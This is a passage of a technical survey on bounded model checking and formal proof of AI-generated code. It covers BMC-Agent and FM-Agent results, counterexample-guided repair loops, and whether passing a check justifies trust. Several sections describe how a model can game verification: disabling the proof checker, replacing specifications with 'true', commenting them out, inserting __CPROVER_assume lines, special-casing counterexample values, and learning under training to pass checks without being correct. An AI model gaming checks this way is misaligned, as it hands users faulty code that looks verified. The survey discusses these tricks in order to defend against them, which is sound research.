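Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as the agents. These were the numbers at each stage:

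| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples from CBMC | 3,670 |
| Groups with the same function and kind of property | 785 |
| Groups that reached the final test for realism | 161 |
| Candidates reported to the researchers | 43 |
| Faults confirmed by reading the source | 21 |

The first drop, from 3,670 to 785, came from grouping duplicates, since one fault can produce many counterexamples. BMC-Agent judged most of the rest impossible or unrealistic. Some of those judgements may be wrong, and nobody has a full list of VibeOS's faults to check them against. The grouping is also coarse, so two different faults in one function can end up in the same group.

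The 21 confirmed faults are in 13 functions. One function, which loads programs into memory, can write past the end of the memory VibeOS has set aside. Another uses the length field of a network packet without checking it, so the computed size of the packet's contents can fall below zero and wrap round to a large number.

Processing took 14.1 hours of computing time, or 85 seconds per function. Sun and colleagues recorded the price of 43 percent of the language model calls, from which they estimate a total cost of about 90 dollars. That is 15 cents per function and a little over four dollars per confirmed fault, not counting the time people spent reviewing the candidates.

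They also removed parts of the system one at a time and reran it on 47 functions that contain 11 of the confirmed faults:

| Version | Candidates | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26 | 11 |
| Without replay | 18 | 7 |
| Without the test for realism | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed settings for CBMC | 6 | 2 |

The last row suggests that the choice of checks and of functions to analyse in full matters a lot. The test for realism matters even more, because BMC-Agent uses the test's verdicts to decide which contracts to revise. It is also the stage that relies most on a language model's judgement. But the table favours the complete version, because it counts only faults on that version's list and leaves out any others a reduced version might have found.

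On 29 checks of Linux drivers, each with a known violation, CBMC alone found 10 violations. BMC-Agent, which adds the preparation, found the same 10 and 8 more. On 27 smaller checks from an Amazon library, which CBMC could mostly handle, the two had identical scores.

#### Reasoning in English instead of with a solver

FM-Agent, a system by Ding and colleagues, also writes a contract for each function, but in English. A language model then reasons step by step about whether the code fulfils the contract. Like BMC-Agent, FM-Agent examines a function's callers. It starts with the functions at the top of the program and works down, so that each contract reflects what the callers need.

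Ding and colleagues illustrate the benefit with CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic produced with its own coding agent. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16 characters, but the list omits `n`, so the function rejects the keyword `nullptr`. A contract that Claude Code wrote from this function alone included the list and so repeated the mistake. The contract based on the callers required only that the function recognise C's keywords, and the function violates it for `nullptr`. FM-Agent then generated a four-line C program that made the compiler fail.

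FM-Agent reported 522 new faults in systems that their developers had already tested. It relies on a language model's reasoning, which is not guaranteed to be correct. In a preliminary experiment, the model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. That is accurate enough to find faults, especially since FM-Agent reports a suspected fault only after a test has triggered it, but not to establish that a function has no faults.

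Sun and colleagues ran both systems on VibeOS and reviewed the reports themselves:

| System | Candidates | Confirmed faults | Functions with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Agent | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| BMC-Agent | 43 | 21 | 13 |

Forty-nine percent of BMC-Agent's candidates were real, compared with 17 percent of FM-Agent's. The comparison is not quite even, because Sun and colleagues found no equivalent of replay in the released version of FM-Agent, and they were judging their own system against a rival.

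The two lists have only four functions in common. In six of the faults FM-Agent found, a function did not behave as its callers expect. For example, a sound driver reports success after part of the playback has failed. BMC-Agent confirmed no faults of this kind in VibeOS, where it mostly found faults involving arithmetic and memory. Together the two systems found faults in 29 functions. Because the lists overlap so little, neither system is likely to have found nearly all the faults.

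#### Confirmation from outside

BMC-Agent also found faults in code that people wrote. Sun and colleagues proposed 42 fixes for Linux drivers, and the maintainers have merged 14. Most of these concern rare failures. For instance, one driver switches off a clock even though the device failed to suspend. Sun and colleagues also confirmed 68 faults in eleven other projects by reading the source. Almost half were in U-Boot, a program that starts operating systems. The maintainers of jq, a data-processing tool, fixed two others and published security notices for them. Seven were in CCC, the only one of the eleven projects that the paper describes as AI-generated.

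The maintainers' decisions are the strongest evidence here, because they are independent of the authors. Daniel Kroening, one of the paper's authors, helped create CBMC and works at Amazon, which partly funded the research. Another, Lucas Cordeiro, develops ESBMC and co-wrote both FormAI papers. For the faults in AI-written code, those in VibeOS and CCC, the evidence is the authors' own review.

### Repairs guided by counterexamples

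A counterexample shows a programmer where to start a repair, and can do the same for a language model. *ESBMC* describes ESBMC-AI, a system that automates such repairs. When ESBMC finds a violation in a C program, ESBMC-AI gives a language model the code, the violated property and the counterexample, and asks for a corrected version. ESBMC-AI accepts the repair if ESBMC finds no violation in the new version, whereas several similar systems accept a repair if the program passes its tests.

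A bounded check covers more inputs than a set of tests, but only for the properties it includes. Suppose a model has to repair `fill`, the function that writes up to ten bytes into an array of eight. It could limit `n` to 8, as in the repair shown earlier, or delete the loop so that `fill` does nothing. With only the built-in checks, ESBMC would pass both repairs. A single test of the array's contents would reject the second, so it is better to use both bounded checking and tests when deciding whether to accept a repair.

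Several recent experiments suggest that feedback from a checker helps a language model reach code that passes. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), software translates generated Java code into formal models, and each verification failure becomes an instruction for the next attempt. All 15 runs on three case studies ended with verified code, while none of 30 single attempts did. A further experiment indicated that the feedback, and not just the repeated attempts, accounted for the success. But the same verifier was used to guide the repairs and to judge whether they had succeeded, so these figures can't show whether the code met the requirement or only passed the verifier's checks.

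*Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) includes a hardware example in which the researchers planted a fault in the design of a RISC-V processor. A language model could not repair the fault unaided. When the prompt included one of the assertions that now failed, the model explained and repaired the fault without being told where it was. Planted faults are useful for testing repairs because anyone can compare the patch with the original design.

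The details of a counterexample also seem to matter. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered 65 questions about what a machine must do in a given situation, and a solver looked for cases that contradicted the answers. The model repaired about 12 more answers (18.5 percentage points) when it was shown such a case than when it was told which requirements were violated. However, it was correcting answers, not code, and VerIbMC's models did no better at finding invariants when they were shown ESBMC's counterexamples. A concrete case probably helps more with correcting a mistake about one situation than with finding a statement that covers every situation.

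Any such loop also needs a correct specification. The tool in *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) assumes it has one. For each suspicious line, it prompts a language model for replacements, up to three times, and stops at the first one that Dafny's verifier accepts. If the specification were too weak, that first patch could be wrong, and the tool would not try another. Yuan and colleagues, whose system consults the user before it runs a bounded check, measured how many of the final programs solved the original coding tasks, so they did not rely on the checker's result alone.

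#### How long such a loop takes

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a mathematical estimate of how many attempts a loop needs. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and passing the solver's check. They assume that every attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability $\delta$, whatever happened before. The probability that a stage takes exactly $k$ attempts is then

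$$(1-\delta)^{k-1}\,\delta$$

and the average is $1/\delta$. Four stages therefore take $4/\delta$ attempts on average. If half of all attempts succeed, that is eight attempts, and if one in ten succeeds, it is 40.

Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials matched this formula and that all of them succeeded. The trials were simulations and involved no actual repairs. They drew the number of attempts from the same probability distribution as the formula, so the results were almost certain to match it.

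The assumption is also doubtful for real models. A model that has misunderstood an error may make the same mistake on each attempt, so further attempts add much less to the chance of success than the first. $\delta$ can even be 0, for example when a program must satisfy two contradictory requirements. No version can then pass a check that properly tests both, and the loop either runs forever or ends when the model changes something it should have left alone, such as an assertion or a precondition.

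## Whether passing a bounded check justifies trusting such code

A repair loop that stops only at a pass delivers nothing but passing programs, sound or faulty. Someone who has not read such a program can trust it on the strength of the check only if five premises hold:

1. A validated counterexample is a good reason to reject a program.
2. The check does not rely on the honesty or skill of whoever wrote the code.
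3. The properties cover the harms that matter to the user.
4. The faults behind those harms appear within the bound.
5. Generating code until it passes does not concentrate faults outside the check.

The first two premises justify using the check as a filter, which removes programs with a validated counterexample and leaves the rest unjudged. The filter is useful even if it detects only one kind of fault in short runs, because every program it removes was faulty. Trusting the programs that remain requires all five premises.

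### What a filter leaves behind

The numbers in this calculation are invented. A language model writes 100 programs, of which 30 are faulty. A bounded check can see the fault in 21 of those, and it raises no false alarms. If the user rejects the 21, then 79 programs remain, and 9 of them are faulty:

$$\frac{30-21}{100-21}=\frac{9}{79}\approx 11\%$$

The filter cut the faulty share from 30 to 11 percent. To get back to 100 programs, the user can ask for new drafts and apply the same filter. Some of the new drafts that pass will also have hidden faults, so the faulty share stays at 11 percent. The user needs about 127 drafts in all.

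The user might instead ask the model to repair the 21. Suppose that four-fifths of the repairs succeed and a fifth only move the fault out of the check's sight. About four repaired programs are then still faulty, along with the original nine:

$$\frac{9+0.2\times 21}{100}=\frac{13.2}{100}\approx 13\%$$

All 100 programs now pass. About 87 of them are sound, instead of 70, but a program picked at random is more likely to be faulty than if the user had rejected the 21 instead of repairing them. This happens whenever repaired programs are faulty more often than those that passed at once. Here, 20 percent of the repaired programs are faulty, compared with 11 percent of the others.

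The next table keeps the 30 faulty programs and the one repair in five that hides a fault, and varies how many of the faults the check can see:

| Faults the check can see | Faulty share after rejection | Faulty share after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

A better check brings the faulty share close to zero if programs that fail it are rejected. If they are repaired instead, the share cannot fall below 6 percent as long as a fifth of the nearly 30 repairs still go wrong. The real floor would probably be lower, because a better check would also catch more of the faulty repairs.

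Nobody knows these numbers for real code, and they can be much less favourable. In VulBench-CPP, sanitizers found faults about as often in programs that passed ESBMC's check as in programs that failed it, so rejecting the programs that failed would hardly have changed the rate of faults found.

### Rejecting programs

When a model can write another draft in a minute, rejecting a program over a genuine counterexample is reasonable even if the fault is latent, like the missing length check in `read_u32`. If the program was usable, the user has lost only that draft.

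A false alarm does more damage in a repair loop than when it only causes a draft to be discarded, because the model changes correct code and may introduce a fault. So it is more important to validate a counterexample before passing it to a model for repair.

The premise about the author holds for the solver, which evaluates the same formula whoever wrote the program. But the premise fails if the author can change the check.

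Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, list several ways for a model to pass a proof check without proving the intended result. It can insert a command that switches the proof checker off, or replace the required result with `true`, which any program satisfies. They therefore locked the specifications and searched the generated code for known tricks. They also foresaw a subtler trick, though no model tried it. A model could open a comment in one block of code and close it in a later block, which would comment out the specification in between.

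In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) take similar precautions in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. They freeze the file up to and including the statement to prove, so the model can change only the proof. A separate tool then checks that the finished file has no gaps and adds no axioms beyond an approved list.

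Bounded checks need protection from the model whose code they check. If generated C code contains its own `__CPROVER_assume(n <= 8)`, CBMC stops considering runs where `n` is greater than 8 and misses any overflow that would follow. A pipeline should search generated code for such assumptions, and keep the harness, the bound and the command-line options where the model can't edit them.

### Whether the properties cover the harms

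A payroll program can stay within every array bound and still pay the wrong person. Somebody has to write a specification to rule that out, and if the model that wrote the code also writes the specification, it may make the same mistake in both.

Who writes the specifications can greatly affect how many faulty programs the check misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 requirements, misreads 10 of them, and writes code that follows the misreadings. If another author writes the specifications and makes one of the same mistakes, the check misses one faulty program. If the model writes them and repeats eight of its mistakes, the check misses eight. A larger bound would not catch the missed programs in either case.

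A successful verification can prove little about a program's answers, as Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, which states what must be true of the result. Dafny had still proved other things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but nothing general about their answers.

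Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had an `ensures` clause that referred to a definition in the specification. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a clause can be meaningful without such a reference. An extended set of tests gives clearer evidence. Of the 1,640 programs, 1,270 passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 that Dafny accepted gave a wrong answer or failed to run properly.

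Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, VCG, which requires a reference to the specification in every component. One agent writes the specification, another writes the code and a third works on the proof. The results for two sets of Rust tasks were:

| Task set | Programs | Fully verified | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
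| Part of VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, and Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many. But a verified program can also fail for the obvious reason that its specification is too weak, like the specification that let a sorting function replace every element with 0.

Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed further checks of their specifications. These checks worked partly by turning the required result into a small program that should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Most of the other programs were probably correct, but had specifications that a faulty program could also have satisfied, or that excluded inputs they should have allowed.

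#### Independent specifications

The remedy is a specification from a source that doesn't share the code's mistakes. Having another agent write it is not enough. All of VCG's agents use the same language model, so they may misread a requirement in the same way. Ganguly and colleagues have one agent write each statement before another tries to prove it, so the second can't choose an easy statement. But the first agent can read the whole program as well as the original problem, so its statement may describe what the code does instead of what it should do.

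A person who confirms each property, as in the system by Yuan and colleagues, is more independent, and so is an older version of the same program. If a model rewrites a function to make it faster, a bounded checker can search for an input on which the two versions differ, much as the first experiments in 1999 compared a multiplier with a reference design. The user then needs no written specification, but any mistake in the old version remains.

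Somebody should test the specification's strength, whoever writes it. *Clover*, an earlier system for Dafny, compared the code, the formal annotations and the English description with one another. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the work on *Clover* showed that models can do well on tests of verified programming by proving too little, unless someone checks the specifications explicitly.

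### Whether the faults appear within the bound

The usual reason for expecting faults within a small bound is the small scope hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes from designs that people wrote and from small errors that researchers planted. None of the studies of generated code described earlier measured how large a bound is needed to expose the faults in that code.

One might expect a similar pattern because models learned to program from human code and make familiar mistakes, such as running a loop once too often. But developers also train and select models for their ability to pass tests, and most tests use small inputs. This removes the faults that small inputs reveal, so a larger share of the remaining faults may appear only in long executions. Gemma's step counter in VulBench-CPP, for example, overflows only after about two billion passes through its loop, though a single case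 doesn't show a pattern.

Even if the hypothesis holds for generated code, it describes faults in general, whereas the user of a passing program has to worry about the faults the check missed. A check that detects 95 percent of faults is a good filter, but if a passing program contains a fault of the kind the check looks for, that fault must lie outside the bound or the permitted inputs. A malicious author who knows the bound can also place harmful behaviour beyond it.

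For many programs, the user does not need the hypothesis. If the unwinding assertions pass, the runs that the harness permits contain no violation of the checked properties beyond the bound, whether accidental or deliberate. This guarantee does not extend to inputs that the harness excludes or to loops that are too long to unroll.

#### Making the program obey the bound

If the checker can't search as far as the program can run, the programmer can stop the program from running further than the search. This function counts the nodes in a linked list, where each node holds the address of the next:

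```c
int list_length(const struct node *p) {
    int count = 0;
    while (p != NULL && count < 50) {
        p = p->next;
        count++;
    }
    return p == NULL ? count : -1;
}
```

The condition `count < 50` limits the loop body to 50 runs, so an unwinding assertion passes at that bound. Without it, the loop would run forever on a list that links back to itself, and no bound would cover every list. Because the function never reads the contents of a 51st node, the harness can represent every possible list using lists of up to 50 nodes, with any links among them and any address after the last.

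Gerard Holzmann, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made this a general requirement in *The Power of Ten* (2006), a set of ten rules for safety-critical C code. One rule requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm without running the program. Loops meant to run forever, such as a scheduler's main loop, are exempt, but a bounded check can examine a single pass through them from any state that satisfies an invariant. Other rules forbid recursion and allocating memory after start-up.

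Linux enforces a similar discipline on eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the running kernel. Before one runs, a verifier in the kernel follows its possible paths and rejects it unless the verifier can establish that it terminates and uses only permitted memory. The verifier at first rejected all loops, but since 2019 it has accepted those it can determine will terminate. It applies the same principle of rejecting code that the analysis can't cover, though it is not a bounded model checker. Users then have to trust the verifier, and researchers have found exploitable errors in it.

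A program can enforce its preconditions in the same way. If a harness assumes that no packet is longer than 1,500 bytes, the program can reject longer packets before it processes them. The assumption then holds in every run, so the clean result applies to any packets the network delivers.

These limits can also introduce faults. `list_length` returns −1 for a valid list of 60 nodes, and a caller may then use −1 as a length. Stopping can also do more harm than continuing. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a number was too large for its 16-bit variable and caused an error. The navigation units responded by shutting down, and the rocket was lost. A limit makes a system safer only if someone has decided what should happen when the program reaches it, and has checked that behaviour as well.

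### Whether generating until it passes hides faults

Suppose a model has to repair the original, faulty `fill`, and the harness permits values of `n` up to 10. CBMC returns a counterexample with `n` equal to 9, and the model adds a line for that value. CBMC then returns 10, and the model adds another:

```c
if (n == 9) n = 8;
if (n == 10) n = 8;
```

No permitted input now causes an overflow. The loop ends after at most eight passes, so the check succeeds even with unwinding assertions on. A call to `fill(11)` still writes past the array, but CBMC gives this version the same result as the better repair, `if (n > 8) n = 8;`.

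A capable model would rarely make such a crude repair to such a simple function, but it might do something equivalent in a function with a hundred lines and a dozen counterexamples. Some evidence comes from preconditions, which can also quickly make a counterexample disappear. When BMC-Agent analysed VibeOS, its guard rejected 95 proposed restrictions over 611 rounds of refinement. Sun and colleagues warn that a counterexample's disappearance "carries no information on its own".

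#### Hard tasks

Selection can favour hidden faults even if the model never sees a counterexample and writes each draft afresh. Take two tasks, again with invented numbers:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 90 | 1 |
| Drafts with a fault the check can see | 8 | 97 |
| Drafts with a fault the check cannot see | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty share of the drafts that pass | 2% | 67% |

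The check wrongly passes two drafts in a hundred on both tasks, but on the hard task correct drafts are too rare to outnumber them. The user can see that drafts for the easy task nearly always pass at once, while those for the hard task take about 33 attempts on average. A program that passed on the fortieth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passed on the first, even if the two results look identical, so pipelines should record the number of attempts.

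Dantas and colleagues give a formula for the length of a repair loop. In their model, the loop is certain to reach the state "Verified" eventually if every attempt has a chance of success above zero, even one in a million. The proof concerns only passing the check, so it would apply equally to a check that missed every serious fault.

#### Training against the check

Training can put the same pressure on the model itself. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using proofs as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, but they have not yet tried it. They note that rewards based on tests can encourage a model to exploit the tests instead of solving the task. A bounded check with a fixed harness and a fixed bound has a similar weakness, because it rewards a program whose fault lies beyond the bound as much as a correct one. Over many rounds, the model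 could learn to write code that passes the check without being correct.

#### Keeping a second check in reserve

The best safeguard is a second check that the model never sees, such as a run with a larger bound, a harness from another source or a set of tests. Its result should serve only to decide whether to accept the program. If the user gives its counterexamples to the model, the model can adapt to this check too, and the user needs a third.

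A reserved check would also give the user an estimate to replace the invented figure of one fifth in the filter calculation. The user would compare how often the check rejects programs that passed on the first attempt with how often it rejects programs that needed repair. If the rates were equal, repair would do no harm of this kind.

None of the repair studies described earlier made this comparison, and the closest figures are hard to interpret. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, some programs were still wrong at the end, but they may never have passed the bounded check. The verified VCG programs that failed hidden tests did pass their check, but the totals include both programs that needed repair and programs that did not, so we can't tell whether repair made such failures more likely.

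### Full proofs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

A full proof covers runs of any length, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that the faults lie within a bound. Its specification can still be wrong, and a model that keeps trying until a proof succeeds can produce a program that exploits a weak specification. The practical question is how often language models can produce such proofs.

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for Rust), usually allowing five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved far fewer. The success rate was probably lower for Verus than for Dafny partly because Verus proofs must handle machine-integer overflow, whereas Dafny's integers are unbounded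 by default. In a sample of the successes, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations.

The task is harder if the model must also write the specification. On *VeriContest* (2026), a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2 percent, and a proof for 13.8 percent when given the code and specification. The proof was by far the hardest of the three. GPT-5.5 completed all three for 6.8 percent of the problems, about what one would expect if success at each were independent, since multiplying the separate rates gives 7.7 percent.

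Proofs have since become much easier to obtain on some tasks. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could prove 4.9 percent of VERINA, a set of 189 small verification problems in Lean. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a rise from 15 to 55 percent at small budgets when a system combines Lean's step-by-step proofs with automatic solvers. The system by Ganguly and colleagues, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model, settled all 189. These results are not directly comparable, because the later systems could make many more attempts and also counted disproving a statement as a success.

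| Study | Language | What the model received | What it had to produce | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best model | Dafny | specification | code and proof | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best model | Verus | specification | code and proof | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best model | Lean | specification | code and proof | 17.9% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | Verus | description in English | specification, code and proof | 6.8% |
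| Ganguly and colleagues, VERINA | Lean | code and statement | proof or refutation | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, translated Rust | Lean | code and statement | proof | 52.7% |

The last row comes from a new set of problems that Ganguly and colleagues created because their system had solved nearly all the old ones. A model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and software translated them into Lean. The translation keeps the Rust program's fixed-width integers, loops and possible failures, so a proof has to deal with all of them. With 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements, the system proved 84 percent of those about edge cases but only 31 percent of those that set out a function's whole contract. Yet it had solved 669 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. These results support the earlier warning in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that success in formal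 mathematics need not carry over to verified code.

The system left 943 of the 2,000 statements unresolved. A user learns almost nothing from such a result, because the program may be faulty, the statement may be wrong, or the proof may be too hard. A bounded checker can at least find a counterexample or rule out failures up to some size. It is therefore the better tool for rejecting bad code, although a proof gives more reason to trust good code.

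Bounded checking and proof also work well in sequence. Ganguly and colleagues tested some statements on sample inputs before trying to prove them, and set aside those that failed. A bounded check could screen statements more thoroughly. This would save effort, because the hardest proofs in their study used more than 300 agents each.

### Advocates and sceptics

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects language models to make proofs of ordinary software common by lowering their cost. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines per line of code. For most software, errors cost less than such a proof. If a model can write the proof, that comparison changes, and Kleppmann says he would then prefer generated code to handwritten code. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes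 about language models, agrees that generated code can benefit greatly from stronger verification and that the models make verification tools easier to use.

The progress on VERINA supports Kleppmann's prediction about cost. He accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but he considers errors in translating between English and formal language "a manageable risk". The evidence so far is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 failed to write a correct specification for over 40 percent of the VeriContest problems, and more than a tenth of VCG's verified programs failed their tests.

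Kleppmann suggests that people will eventually stop reading generated code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. The comparison only partly holds, because a compiler does the same task for millions of users, who would notice if it did it badly, while each generated program has its own specification, which perhaps one person has read.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, discussed and used its proof. Proofs about programs, they said, are long and dull, so nobody would read them. Proof checkers have largely resolved this objection, because they can check a dull proof as easily as an elegant one. But no machine can confirm that a specification expresses what its user wants, so people still need to read specifications.

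Other advocates want to verify much more than ordinary software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and others propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee could be a probability instead of a certainty. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for such a proof to rule out the most serious threats.

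The outcome of that dispute matters less for most code, because many useful properties concern only the program's own data. A proof or an exhaustive bounded check can show that a medical calculator never returns a dose above the limit in its table. Neither method can show that the limit is right for the patient, which is a medical question.
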